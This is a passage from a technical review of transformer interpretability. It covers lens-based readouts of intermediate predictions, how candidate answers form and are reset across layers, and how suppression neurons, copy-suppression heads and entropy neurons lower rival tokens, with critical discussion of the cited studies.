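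The first check compared each token's average probability under the lens with its average probability in the model's output. The two matched closely, but this is weak evidence, because training the lens to match the output also pushes the lens's average probabilities towards the output's.

Predictions can also give common tokens the right average probability but rank them first far too often. Suppose a state encodes only that the current token is "of", and "␣the" follows "of" 30% of the time. The best prediction from that state gives "␣the" a probability of 30% every time. This average is correct, but "␣the" may be the top guess after every "of", while a model that used the full context might rank it first only about 30% of the time. Counting top guesses therefore makes a lack of information look like a preference for common tokens.

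As a second check, Gupta and colleagues retrained the lens after reducing the influence of "the" on the training loss by a factor of 1,000, so that it counted about as much as a token ranked between 101st and 1,000th. In Pythia 6.9B, "the" was still the second most common top guess in early layers. The result for "the" is therefore unlikely to come only from its frequency in the lens's training data.

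But the researchers reduced the weight of only this one token, so the other nine could influence the lens as before. The lens also kept the model's unembedding, so if "the" has a similar unembedding row to other common words, a map trained to raise those words would raise "the" as well. Reducing the weight of all ten tokens would be a stronger test.

Gupta and colleagues also argue that a biased lens would favour common tokens at every layer, since each layer's map is trained on the same objective. But later states contain more information about the next token, so a lens that predicts common tokens when it has little information would do so mainly in early layers.

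In an appendix, *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) concludes that the logit lens may miss intermediate predictions, while the tuned lens may produce ones that the model never made. The paper compared bigram predictions, which use only the current token (for example, giving "␣the" a high probability after "of"), with the output of a trained linear map from the input embeddings, before any layer had run. Their surprisals correlated at 0.94 in Pythia 1B and 0.92 in a version of GPT-2 Small, but only 0.62 in Pythia 160M.

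This weakens the explanation that Gupta and colleagues give for the early guesses. They argue that guessing common tokens is the best strategy for a model with little context, and that the model learns this strategy during pretraining. But pretraining optimizes only the final output, whereas the lens is trained to predict well at every layer. The strategy may therefore come from the lens rather than the model. The evidence shows that early states contain enough information for a rough guess, usually a common token, but not that the model itself first promotes common tokens and then replaces them.

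### How answer options gather

Multiple-choice questions make candidates easier to follow because the valid answers are known in advance. Gupta and colleagues used four tasks, including MMLU (general-knowledge questions with answers A to D) and SST (classifying film reviews as positive or negative). Each prompt began with four solved examples. The researchers used the tuned lens to track the average rank of each valid answer.

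The valid answers usually rose to the top ranks within the first half of the layers and continued to compete in the second half. On MMLU, the leading letter in Pythia 6.9B kept changing, with some preference for A in the middle layers. On SST, "positive" led on average until the last layer. Gupta and colleagues call the first step option collection and the second option reasoning. But the solved examples in the prompt already contain the labels, so the first step could be little more than copying them.

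The study by Wiegreffe and colleagues is a partial check, since it used the logit lens. On this task, MLPs in Olmo 7B Instruct promoted all four answer letters about equally, which is consistent with Geva and colleagues' account that MLPs promote groups of candidates. However, attention in layers 26, 27 and 29 (of layers 0 to 31) separated the correct letter from the others. Only one to four of the 32 heads in each layer had a noticeable effect on any letter.

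Candidates can also appear because they are typical in similar text, even when the prompt rules them out. When Wiegreffe and colleagues labelled the options Q, Z, R and X, Olmo and a small Qwen model first gave noticeable probability to the invalid answers A, B, C and D. They switched to the correct labels only at layer 29 in Olmo and layer 23 in Qwen. With the labels 1 to 4, the probability of the letters stayed negligible in Olmo. These results are better evidence of predictions based on typical text than the early common tokens are, because they come from the logit lens, which has no trained map that could supply such predictions.

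### Copying a state from one task to another

Gupta and colleagues also tested option gathering without a lens. They took the state at the last position of an SST prompt, patched it into the same layer of a run on an MMLU question, and checked whether the model answered with a letter, a sentiment label or something else.

After a patch in the early layers, the model still answered with one of the letters A to D. When the patch was beyond a certain depth, it answered the MMLU question with "positive" or "negative". This switch had to happen somewhere, since copying the state after the last layer always reproduces the SST answer, but it came well before the last layer and was fairly abrupt. After an earlier patch, the remaining layers could still get the letters from the rest of the MMLU prompt, whereas after a later one they no longer replaced the sentiment label, even though the MMLU prompt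 was still available at the earlier positions.

The researchers compared this depth with the first layer at which the tuned lens ranked all the valid answers above every other token. The two depths agreed well in three models. In Llama 3 8B, the transition appeared too late with the lens, partly because "neutral", which was not a valid answer, ranked among the top tokens on SST.

The patch shows the layer at which the state limits the model's output to one task's set of answers. It does not show that both sentiment labels become candidates before one is selected, because a state that already encoded only "positive" would give the same result. Testing the order requires a second patch between two prompts from the same task with different correct answers. If both labels become candidates first, the specific answer should transfer only at a later layer than the set of labels.

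Wiegreffe and colleagues ran both kinds of patch on Olmo and found a different order. When they moved the correct answer from one letter to another, copying the last position's state changed the model's choice starting at layer 24. When the two prompts used different labels, such as letters and digits, the new label took over only at layer 29. They suggest that layer 24 may encode the correct option's position in the list, and layer 29 the label at that position. If so, the model chooses an option before it chooses which set of labels to use.

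Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) found signs of an even earlier choice in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*. They trained classifiers on the internal states of Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B as the models read multiple-choice school science questions. At the line break after the last option, a classifier could already tell which option was correct. When the researchers shuffled the letters but kept the options in order, the classifier could still identify the correct option's position but not its new letter. Classifiers could identify the letter only in late layers, near the point where the model had to answer.

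Patching the directions that this classifier used had almost no effect at the line break and changed the answer strongly only at the opening bracket just before the letter. The correct option's position was therefore decodable early, but not in a form that controlled the output. A different direction, which marks whether a single option is correct, affected the answer earlier. Copying it at the line breaks after the options, matched by letter, closed as much as 87% of the gap in the answer's logit in Llama and as much as 45% in Qwen.

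## What a reset between layers could mean

When a candidate's score rises, the state already contains other things, such as the current token, the earlier pieces of its word and weaker guesses about what comes next. A reset here means that some of this older content stops affecting what later layers or the unembedding read from the state. The word could describe three different changes:

- The state stops representing the current token and starts representing the next one.
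- At the last token of a word, the state stops recording the word's separate pieces.
- A guess based on context replaces an earlier, cruder guess.

Evidence for one of these changes is not evidence for the others, and they can occur at different depths.

### Cancelling old content or outweighing it

A layer can't overwrite the residual stream, because it only adds to it. Let $d$ be a vector of length 1 that points in the direction of some old content, and let $\Delta^{\ell}$ be everything that layer $\ell$ adds. Then

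$$d\cdot h^{\ell}=d\cdot h^{\ell-1}+d\cdot\Delta^{\ell}$$

$$\frac{d\cdot h^{\ell}}{\lVert h^{\ell}\rVert}=\frac{d\cdot h^{\ell-1}+d\cdot\Delta^{\ell}}{\lVert h^{\ell-1}+\Delta^{\ell}\rVert}$$

In the first line, the old content disappears only if the layer writes an equal and opposite amount along $d$. The second line gives the content's share of the whole state, which is what matters after normalisation. This share also falls if the layer lengthens the state without writing anything along $d$. If every layer lengthened the state by 5% in this way, the share would fall to about a tenth of its starting value over 48 layers.

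A later layer can pick out and amplify content that was outweighed, because that content is still in the state. If the content was cancelled, it is gone from that position unless attention brings it back from another one.

Some components do write cancelling vectors. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) reports neurons in OPT models that fire for only one to five tokens, usually variants of the same word, whatever the context. The largest model (66 billion parameters) has 5,351 of them. One neuron in layer 10 fires on "school" and its variants, then raises the scores of tokens such as "girl", "boy" and "␣district" and lowers the score of "school" itself. Over 80% of these neurons write vectors that point away from the tokens that trigger them, while random vectors would do so about half the time.

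Voita and colleagues conclude that the model explicitly removes information about the current token instead of only obscuring it with later updates. But the direction of a neuron's output doesn't show how much of that information it cancels, or whether the prediction would get worse without the cancellation.

Attention heads can also cancel earlier content. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) identifies heads in a four-layer transformer that consistently remove what earlier heads wrote to the residual stream. The paper links this to an older suggestion that some components free up space in the stream, because a model has far more neurons and head outputs than the stream has dimensions. Splitting a logit into direct contributions can then be misleading, because the split includes an early head's effect even when a later head has undone it.

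Patrawala and colleagues found a more widespread but mostly partial cancellation between neighbouring layers. In the affected models, the outputs of neighbouring layers have an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, so if both outputs are equally long, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. In Llama 3.1 8B, the amount of cancellation varies by direction. The researchers calculated how a layer responds to small changes along the main directions of the previous layer's output. The layer reversed the change almost completely along many of these directions but strengthened it by about half along others.

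Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average, so the cancellation mostly affects what the previous layer added. The comparison covers only what layers write, so it doesn't show whether any layer cancels the current token's embedding.

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) compares each layer's output with the whole state it receives to see whether layers erase older content. The test used Llama 3.1 70B on ten mathematical word problems. After a few early layers, the outputs of most layers in the first half of the model pointed against the existing state. This changed sharply around the middle, and the outputs of later layers mostly pointed in the same direction as the state. The researchers interpret this as a change from erasing features to strengthening them.

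By contrast, *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* describes updates as roughly perpendicular to the state at every depth in its Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models. Such updates could still erase content. Suppose a state of length 10 contains old content of length 1. An update that removes only this content has a cosine similarity of −0.1 with the state, so it is nearly perpendicular. An update that slightly shrinks the entire state also has a negative cosine similarity, but it erases nothing in particular. Cosine similarity therefore doesn't show what a layer removes, and Csordás and colleagues add that it doesn't reveal new features written at the same time.

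### From the current token to the next

*Bigram Subnetworks* reports that much of the change from representing the current token to representing the next one happens in the first layer. For each layer, the researchers fitted one linear map from the states to the input embeddings and another from the states to the final states. They calculated the typical angle by which each map rotates a state. A smaller angle means the two representations are more alike.

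They also searched for a bigram subnetwork, a small set of weights that predicts the next token from the current token alone when nearly all other weights are set to zero. The first layer had a similar effect in full models and in these subnetworks:

| Network | Rotation to | Before layer 1 | After layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | input embeddings | 0° | 56.2° |
| GPT-2 Large | final states | 70.5° | 46.3° |
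| Bigram subnetwork of Pythia 160M | input embeddings | 0° | 47.0° |
| Bigram subnetwork of Pythia 160M | final states | 68.5° | 34.5° |

About 10 million weights were enough for good bigram predictions regardless of the model's size, with the largest share in the first MLP. The bigram subnetwork in Pythia 1B contained only 0.17% of the weights outside the embeddings. The models depend on these subnetworks. Removing a subnetwork made its model just repeat one frequent token, while removing the same number of random weights had almost no effect.

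However, the rotation does not show that the model discards the current token, because a rotation moves content to other directions without losing any of it. The bigram subnetwork predicts the next token from the current one, so its states must still carry information about the current token after the first layer. In GPT-2 Large, the first layer covers only about a third of the angle to the final states, and later layers cover the rest.

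Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, place the change much later. They applied the logit lens to Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer open model from Google that uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. On 1,000 Wikipedia sequences, they counted how often the lens's top five tokens included the current token and how often they included the actual next token. Around layer 17, the next token began to appear more often than the current one.

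The depth of this shift varied between positions. In a passage containing "musical chord into", the lens at "musical" still gave "musical" at layer 20 and switched to "instrument" at layer 21. At "into", it stopped giving the current token by layer 7 and then gave mostly unrelated fragments, such as "lenker", until about layer 18. Lys and colleagues found similar transitions in a Llama and a Mistral model and concluded that no single layer marks the shift.

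*The Grounding Gap* (2026) reports another sign of a late change. In Gemma-3-4B, the number of sparse autoencoder features tied to the content of the next token rose from about 1,500 at layer 17 to 3,500 at layer 24. The matching layer number is probably a coincidence, since the two Gemma models differ in size and design.

### Why the shift looks both early and late

These studies use different readouts, so their results can both be correct for the same state. Suppose that after the first layer, a state has 5 units along the current token's embedding and 3 units along a separate direction that the model uses to store the likely next token. The logit lens compares the state with the unembedding rows, so it ranks the current token first. A fitted map can be trained to discard the 5 units and convert the other 3 into a prediction of the next token.

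If layer 20 then moves the stored prediction to the next token's unembedding row and cancels the 5 units, the logit lens output changes at layer 20. The fitted map would have found the prediction at layer 1. Neither layer alone shows when the model stops using the current token.

*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* found such a gap within single models. In the 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 and OLMo2, a trained lens recovered some of the final predictions at layer 1, but the logit lens recovered almost none until the last phase of processing.

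The results also vary by model. *interpreting GPT* reports that early layers of GPT-2 almost never look like the input under the logit lens, whereas the same method shows the current token in several early layers of Gemma-2-2B. A claim that transformers switch from the current token to the next at a particular depth therefore needs to specify both the model and the readout.

Lys and colleagues also tested whether it helps to weaken what the stream carries forward. They trained small GPT-2-style models with 12 layers and changed the usual sum at one layer to

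$$h^{\ell}=\alpha h^{\ell-1}+F^{\ell}$$

where $F^{\ell}$ is what the layer adds. With $\alpha$ below 1, the layer shrinks all the old content at once, without having to write a cancelling vector. When the researchers chose the layer in advance, doing this at the first layer worked best. When the model could learn where to do it, it settled on the last layer, and accuracy on four text collections rose by 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points.

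The two locations fit the idea of an early and a late change, but the gains are small. Shrinking the old state also makes the layer's own output relatively stronger, which could help for reasons unrelated to the current token.

### Why a model keeps old tokens until the end

A state that represents the next token may still need to record past tokens, because later positions read it through attention. For example, when "Ada" appears again in a text that has mentioned "Ada Lovelace", some attention heads attend to the position after the earlier "Ada" and copy "Lovelace" from it. This works only if the state at "Lovelace" records that the previous token was "Ada".

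Kim (2026), in *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, tested how long this record lasts. He trained an ordinary 12-layer transformer, then trained linear classifiers, or probes, to recover the previous token from the state at each position. The probes' average surprisal rose abruptly in the last two layers. Surprisal is easier to compare when converted to perplexity, where a value of 9 is equivalent to choosing among nine equally likely tokens.

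| Basis for guessing the previous token | Loss in nats | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| State after layer 10 | 2.16 | about 9 |
| State after layer 12 | 3.98 | about 54 |
| Current token alone | 5.24 | about 189 |
| Last state of an untrained transformer | 7.11 | about 1,200 |

The timing makes sense, because attention in layer 12 reads the states that leave layer 11. No other position reads the state that leaves layer 12. Only the unembedding uses it, so a record of the previous token is useful there only if it helps predict the next token. The probe still did better after layer 12 than a guess from the current token alone, so some of the record remained.

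The model also used this record. When Kim removed the three heads that attended most strongly to the previous token, the loss on tokens that the model could have copied from earlier text rose by 0.300 nats, compared with 0.018 nats when Kim removed control heads.

Kim then split the two jobs a state normally performs between two stacks of layers with separate weights, one that stores context and one that makes the prediction. In the version with 12 layers per stack whose prediction stack always reads the final stored states, the storage stack kept the record through its last layer, with a probe loss of 2.03. In the prediction stack, the loss rose gradually from 3.44 at layer 4 to 4.45 at layer 12. The abrupt change in the ordinary transformer may therefore occur because one stream does both jobs.

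Experiments on a smaller version, with six layers per stack, come closest to testing a literal reset. Its prediction stack starts from a fresh embedding of the current token and reads the stored context through attention. This gave a validation loss of 2.801 nats per token, compared with 2.826 when the prediction stack continued from the storage stack's final state. Starting from the same learned placeholder at every position gave 2.805, so access to a fresh token embedding explains little of the difference.

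The reset seems to help a little, though Kim trained each of the two variants only once. Kim also built the reset into the model, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary transformer learns to perform one.

### Whether the pieces of a word disappear

The tokenizer of Llama 2 7B splits "northeastern" into "␣n", "ort", "he" and "astern". Once the model has assembled the word at "astern", it may no longer need to record "he" there. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) presents evidence that this record fades.

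"Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs" describes linear probes trained on the states of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B to recover the current token, the next token and the previous three. The researchers tested the probes on multi-token words in Wikipedia and on names in factual prompts. At the last token of a word or name, the probes' accuracy fell sharply in the early layers, for both that token and the ones before it. The effect was much weaker at the first and middle tokens of names and did not appear at other tokens. The researchers call it token erasure and interpret it as a trace of the process that assembles words.

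The effect is clear on average but unreliable for identifying individual words. The researchers scored token sequences by how much the probes' confidence dropped between layers 1 and 9, then used the scores to divide Wikipedia articles into units. In Llama 2 7B, 44.9% of the multi-token sequences they recovered were words or names, but these included under 2% of the multi-token words in the articles. In Llama 3 8B, only 5% of the recovered sequences were words or names. Some of the others were meaningful phrases, such as "gold medalists", which the evaluation did not count.

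Information may still be present when a probe fails to find it. The model might replace separate records of "he" and "astern" with one representation of "northeastern", from which it could still work out the spelling. A linear probe could read "he" from this representation only if "northeastern" had appeared often enough in its training data for it to learn the connection. If "he" has its own direction in the state, the probe can recognise it even in words it wasn't trained on.

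Feucht and colleagues checked whether their probes had seen too few names during training. Token sequences from names were about as rare in the training data as other test sequences, with a median of zero occurrences for both, so a simple imbalance is unlikely. But this also means that the probes had never seen most of the names, so they would have failed on a name-specific representation even if it fully encoded the spelling.

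Kaplan and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B can usually write out a word from the state at its last token, which supports the idea that the information changes format. The word's pieces must have been recoverable from that one state, at least by a model that knows how words are spelled. However, most successes came from early layers, where the erasure may have been incomplete. A stronger test would use states only from layers where the probes fail.

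A split word's state also has room for a record of its pieces. Busigin and Pinter would count a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the whole word's state as successful assembly, but even then, the component perpendicular to the whole word's state is about 31% as long as the split word's state. That component might contain information about the split or something unrelated.

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) is relevant to this question but doesn't test it. It distinguishes attention heads that copy tokens from heads that copy the meaning of a word. When the researchers removed heads from Llama 2 7B, the two roles were easier to separate for words of two or three tokens than for single-token words. This fits the idea that the model represents the whole word as well as its pieces. But token-copying heads can get each piece from its own position, so their success doesn't show whether the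 last position still records all of them.

There is therefore no direct evidence that the model deletes the pieces. The neurons that Voita and colleagues studied could remove the identity of the last token, but they fire on a token regardless of its context, so they wouldn't explain why the effect is strongest at the ends of words.

### Replacing an early guess

Most of the common tokens that the tuned lens ranks first in early layers lose that place before the output. A new candidate can take the lead without any change to the old one, so the drop in rank alone does not show a reset.

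In the worked example of a four-layer model, layer 3 raises B's logit above A's but leaves all the support for A in the state. Layer 4 then cancels that support, when B is already ahead. A plot of only the top-ranked token would make layer 3 look like the reset and would not show the cancellation at layer 4.

To tell overtaking from cancellation in a real model, researchers need to track the old token's logit relative to the average logit across the vocabulary. If it stays the same while the new token's logit rises, the new token has overtaken the old one. If it falls, the cause may still be that the state vector has grown longer, because normalisation then shrinks the contribution of everything already in it. Only a layer output that points against the old token's contribution is evidence of cancellation. Geva and colleagues' results for GPT-2 mostly fit overtaking.

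Patrawala and colleagues hypothesize that one layer writes several possible features and the next layer uses the context to remove the wrong ones. This "propose-and-reject" mechanism would involve real clearing. For example, at "202" in "1,808,202", one layer might add features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might keep only "million".

The cancellation the researchers measured was most common at numbers, dates and punctuation, and it became more frequent later in long texts. Both findings fit the hypothesis that context guides the cancellation, but the researchers did not test it. The proposed features also concern the meaning of the current text and need not be candidates for the next token.

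A model doesn't seem to need systematic cancellation between neighbouring layers to replace an early guess. GPT-2 models show no such cancellation, yet GPT-2 XL also usually replaces its early guesses with other tokens. Layers further apart could still cancel each other's contributions in particular cases.

### Activation, reset and suppression as a sequence

One could combine these ideas into the hypothesis that a model first activates several candidates, then resets the state, and finally suppresses the remaining rivals. No published source seems to propose this exact sequence. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* comes closest, with a three-phase account whose middle phase is "overriding". *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) describes four stages and places the removal of obsolete features in the last one, so the reset and the suppression would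 happen together.

For a reset to be a separate stage, old content would have to decrease at a similar depth for most tokens, after candidates appear and before the model suppresses the ones it rejects. The known examples of clearing don't follow this pattern. OPT's token-detecting neurons act in the first half of the network, cancellation between neighbouring layers is strongest in the first two thirds, and Kim's transformer keeps its record of the previous token almost to the end.

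The hypothesis also needs a causal test, because a model might clear old content without its predictions depending on the removal. Researchers could measure the old content that a layer cancels, add it back to the state, and run the remaining layers. If the model depends on the reset, this should worsen its predictions more than an equally large change in an unrelated direction.

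## How rival candidates are suppressed

Because only differences between logits affect the probabilities, suppression has to be defined relative to a baseline. Subtracting 2 from the logit of "tea" has exactly the same effect as adding 2 to the logit of every other token. A common solution is to compare each token's change with the mean change over the vocabulary $V$:

$$s_v=\Delta u_v-\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{w\in V}\Delta u_w$$

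A component suppresses token $v$ if $s_v$ is negative and promotes it if $s_v$ is positive. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* centres the unembedding weights so that the logit changes from any component average zero across the vocabulary.

A suppressed token can still become more probable. Suppose A has a probability of 0.7, B has 0.2, and thousands of other tokens share the remaining 0.1. A component suppresses both A and B, subtracting 3 from A's logit and 1 from B's. B's probability rises from 0.20 to 0.35 because A's logit fell further. B can also gain without any change to its own logit, as in the last layer of the worked four-layer example. To find out whether suppression helped one token overtake another, a researcher has to compare their logits directly.

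### Prediction and suppression neurons

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for neurons that suppress or promote a small set of tokens. They multiplied each neuron's output vector $c$ by the unembedding, which gives one number per vocabulary token, $z=W_Uc$. If a neuron has specific targets, most of these numbers are close to zero and a few are extreme. Two statistics detect this pattern, written here as in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), with $\mu$ for the mean of the numbers and $\sigma$ for their standard deviation:

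$$\text{kurtosis}=\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_v\left(\frac{z_v-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4-3,\qquad \text{skew}=\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_v\left(\frac{z_v-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^3$$

Skew and excess kurtosis are both zero for a bell curve. High kurtosis means that a few tokens have extreme values, and the sign of the skew shows whether those values are mostly high or low. Prediction and suppression neurons both have high kurtosis, but skew is positive for prediction neurons and negative for suppression neurons. For example, a neuron that lowers 100 of 50,000 tokens equally and leaves the rest unchanged would have an excess kurtosis of about 495 and a skew of about −22. Both formulas subtract the mean $\mu$, so they use the same baseline as the definition of suppression.

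In GPT-2 Medium, one prediction neuron makes the numbers between 1700 and 2050, which often occur as years, more likely. One suppression neuron makes tokens that contain an opening parenthesis less likely. Other neurons, called partition neurons, divide the whole vocabulary in two. One of these makes tokens that begin with a space more likely and all other tokens less likely.

Gurnee and colleagues examined five GPT-2 Medium models, each trained from a different random seed. In all five, prediction neurons became steadily more common after the network's midpoint, before a sudden shift towards suppression neurons at the very end. Five Pythia models showed largely the same pattern, so it doesn't depend on GPT-2's use of one matrix for both embedding and unembedding.

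*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* extended the count to 16 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families. Prediction neurons appeared around the middle layers and were most common about 85% of the way through the model, but suppression neurons outnumbered them in the last few layers. In the best Phi models, nearly 15% of the neurons in a layer were prediction neurons and 25% were suppression neurons, five to eight times the density in GPT-2.

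The logit lens predictions also approached the model's final output fastest in the layers where prediction neurons were becoming common. This is only a correlation, since attention and all the other neurons operate in the same layers.

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that late MLPs build predictions by suppressing tokens as well as promoting them. This fits an earlier finding by Geva and colleagues that some neurons lower the top token's score in late layers.

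### Why suppression neurons fire before the tokens they lower

Gurnee and colleagues found that suppression neurons fire far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. For instance, a neuron that lowers the probability of years is especially likely to fire just before "1970". The researchers suggest that such neurons fire when a year is plausible but not certain. Many prediction and suppression neurons act on the same tokens, so their errors could partly cancel, giving a better estimate of how likely a year is.

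*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* tested this idea on 24-token passages, half of which ended in a token with the suffix "-ing". The researchers recorded the activations of 32 prediction and suppression neurons in GPT-2 XL at the second-to-last token, where the model predicts the last one. They then trained linear classifiers on these activations to tell whether the last token would end in "-ing".

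The best single-neuron classifiers used suppression neurons and were about as accurate as the model's own predictions. Classifiers that combined several neurons were more accurate than any single-neuron classifier and sometimes than the model itself.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model. Its score counts only its top-ranked token, so a model that gave "-ing" tokens a combined probability of 0.6 but ranked "the" first would be marked wrong. The researchers also trained the classifiers specifically for this question. The result shows that several neurons carry different information about the suffix, which the ensemble idea requires. It doesn't show that the model combines these neurons in the same way, or that its prediction would get worse without them.

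In another experiment, the researchers ran each layer in a five-layer block twice. Repeating blocks in the second half of the model made the output distribution narrower, and repeating them at 80–90% of the depth also improved scores on some benchmarks. They link this to late layers removing irrelevant features. But repeating a layer also repeats its attention and its prediction neurons, which are most common at that depth. Promoting the leading token more strongly would also narrow the distribution.

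### What a neuron's weights leave out

As Oskin also found, a neuron's output weights don't show when it is active or whether its activation is positive. In the gated MLPs of most recent models, the activation of a neuron is a product:

$$m=\mathrm{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}}\cdot x)$$

Here $x$ is the normalised state, and Swish keeps large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. The second factor can be positive or negative, so the neuron can add its output vector to the stream or subtract it.

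*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) describes a neuron in OLMo 7B whose output vector lowers "when". If the state contains time-related tokens but not yet "when", the neuron's activation is negative, so it raises "when". If the state contains neither, the activation is positive and the neuron lowers "when" further. Classifying the neuron by its weights alone would label it a suppression neuron in both cases.

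Gerstner and Schütze point out that reversing the signs of both $w_{\text{in}}$ and the output vector leaves a gated neuron's behaviour unchanged but reverses the skew. The same neuron can therefore count as a prediction neuron or a suppression neuron, depending on how training set the signs. This makes the counts less reliable for the Llama and Qwen models, which have gated MLPs. In GPT-2 and Pythia, strong activations are always positive, so the sign of the skew is informative. For many of the gated neurons that Gerstner and Schütze examined, activations of one sign were much larger than those of the other, so recording activations on ordinary text could often show which label fits.

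They also measured the cosine similarity between $w_{\text{in}}$ and the output vector, which avoids the sign problem because reversing both vectors doesn't change it. In all 12 gated models they tested, the median was positive in early and middle layers, where neurons tend to add more of what they detect, and negative at the end, where neurons tend to remove it. This supports late suppression in gated models without relying on skew, though they had not yet tested it with ablations.

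Single neurons were harder to interpret. One neuron in the last layer of OLMo 7B removes the direction for "again". It often fires at punctuation before "meanwhile" or "instead", so it may keep the model from predicting the similar word "again". But after "once", where "again" is a plausible next word, the neuron slightly promotes "again".

### Heads that suppress copying

Attention heads can suppress tokens as well, and the best-understood case is head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small (counting from zero). McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found that it mostly lowers tokens that the model is about to repeat from the context. In "All's fair in love and", the steps are:

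1. Earlier layers copy "love" from the context and predict it as the next token.
2. At "and", the head detects this prediction and attends back to "love".
3. The head writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love", which makes other tokens, such as "war", more probable.

The head's weights support both parts of this account. The researchers calculated from the weights how the head responds to each token in the vocabulary. For 84.7% of tokens, attending to the token made it one of the ten that the head lowered most. For 95.7%, when the state predicted the token, the head gave its highest attention score to an earlier copy of it.

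To measure how much of the head's behaviour this explains, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else it does. They kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the logit lens ranked as the most likely next tokens. From each of these, they kept only the part that lowers the token itself. They then compared the resulting change in the model's predictions with the change from replacing the head's entire direct contribution with its average:

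$$\text{effect explained}=1-\frac{\bar D_{\text{copy suppression only}}}{\bar D_{\text{average output}}}$$

Each $\bar D$ is the average KL divergence from the model's normal output. On ordinary web text, copy suppression explained 76.9% of the head's effect. This evidence is unusually complete for a single component because it covers general text rather than a task chosen to suit the explanation. The researchers don't explain exactly when the head acts or how strongly.

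Copy suppression lowers the model's average loss, but it can work against the correct answer. "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary", the name that occurs once. Three heads in GPT-2 Small raise the score for "Mary" by copying it to the output, and head 7 then lowers that score. Removing the three copying heads leaves head 7 with less to suppress, so the score falls by less than those heads had added. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of this effect, called self-repair, in this experiment to head 7 and a similar head in the last layer.

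### Copying develops before suppression

On the same task, Pythia models have heads that do the opposite and lower the wrong name's score. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, traced these heads through training. Early on, the models get worse at choosing between the two names while their general next-token predictions keep improving. At step 2,000 of 143,000, Pythia 160M prefers "Mary" to "John" in only 31.7% of prompts.

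By this point, some heads already copy the repeated name. Replacing their outputs with their averages on prompts without a repeated name shifted the logit difference by 0.80 towards the correct name. Changing the name that these heads read at its first mention also changed which name they supported.

The head that later suppresses "John" is almost inactive at the same step:

| Training step of Pythia 160M | Attention to the second "John" | Direct effect on "John" |
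|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.9% | −0.03 |
| 3,000 | 84.9% | −1.34 |
| 143,000 | 93.4% | −6.22 |

Dahiya and Blondin then copied this head's final weights into the model from step 2,000. The logit of "Mary" minus that of "John" rose from −0.75 to 0.85, which closed 35% of the gap to the fully trained model. The same experiment closed 68% of the gap in Pythia 410M and 41% in Pythia 1B. In the fully trained 160M model, replacing the head's output with its average reduced the logit difference from 3.79 to 1.13, but the model still preferred the correct name in 78% of prompts.

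The transplant is strong evidence that the head's learned weights help correct the error, and the second test shows that other components help too. The reason copying develops first is unknown. Suppression might be useful only once there is a copied token to suppress, or the order might come from the training data.

### Neurons that lower confidence

Some neurons weaken the leading candidate without targeting any particular token. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied last-layer neurons that have large output weights but barely change the logits directly. Gurnee and colleagues had called them entropy neurons and proposed that they act through the final normalisation.

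The unembedding maps some directions of the state almost to zero. An entropy neuron writes along these directions, so $W_Uc\approx 0$ for its output vector $c$. But the vector still makes the state longer, and normalisation divides by a number $\sigma$ that grows with the length. If the neuron has activation $m$, the logits are approximately

$$u\approx\frac{W_Uh}{\sigma(h+mc)}$$

Suppose two tokens have logits of 4 and 2, and no other token matters. The first then has a probability of 0.88. If the neuron doubles $\sigma$, the logits become 2 and 1, and the probability falls to 0.73. Under the definition above, the neuron suppresses every token whose logit is above the mean and promotes every token whose logit is below it, without changing their ranking.

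To test this, Stolfo and colleagues replaced the activations of six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small with their averages, once normally and once with $\sigma$ held at its original value. The replacement affected the loss much less when $\sigma$ was held fixed. For 100 random neurons, holding $\sigma$ fixed made no significant difference. They also found entropy neurons in larger models, including Llama 2 7B.

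Entropy neurons seem to reduce the loss from confident mistakes. When a passage repeats in GPT-2 Small's input, the model becomes very confident because it can copy the continuation. Preventing one entropy neuron's activation from rising above its usual level made the model even more confident, reducing its output entropy by up to 70%. On ordinary text, the neuron slightly increased the loss when the model was right but prevented large losses when the model was confidently wrong.

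Stolfo and colleagues also describe token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's score in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. One such neuron in Pythia 410M suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. Yet this moves the output closer to the overall token frequencies, probably because the model otherwise predicts common tokens too often.

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) confirmed the role of normalisation in another way. They retrained GPT-2 models to work with a constant in place of $\sigma$, which increased the loss only slightly. Removing the contextual variation of three entropy neurons raised the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the retrained model, which was also overconfident. The researchers suspect that the disabled neurons are only part of the reason for this overconfidence.

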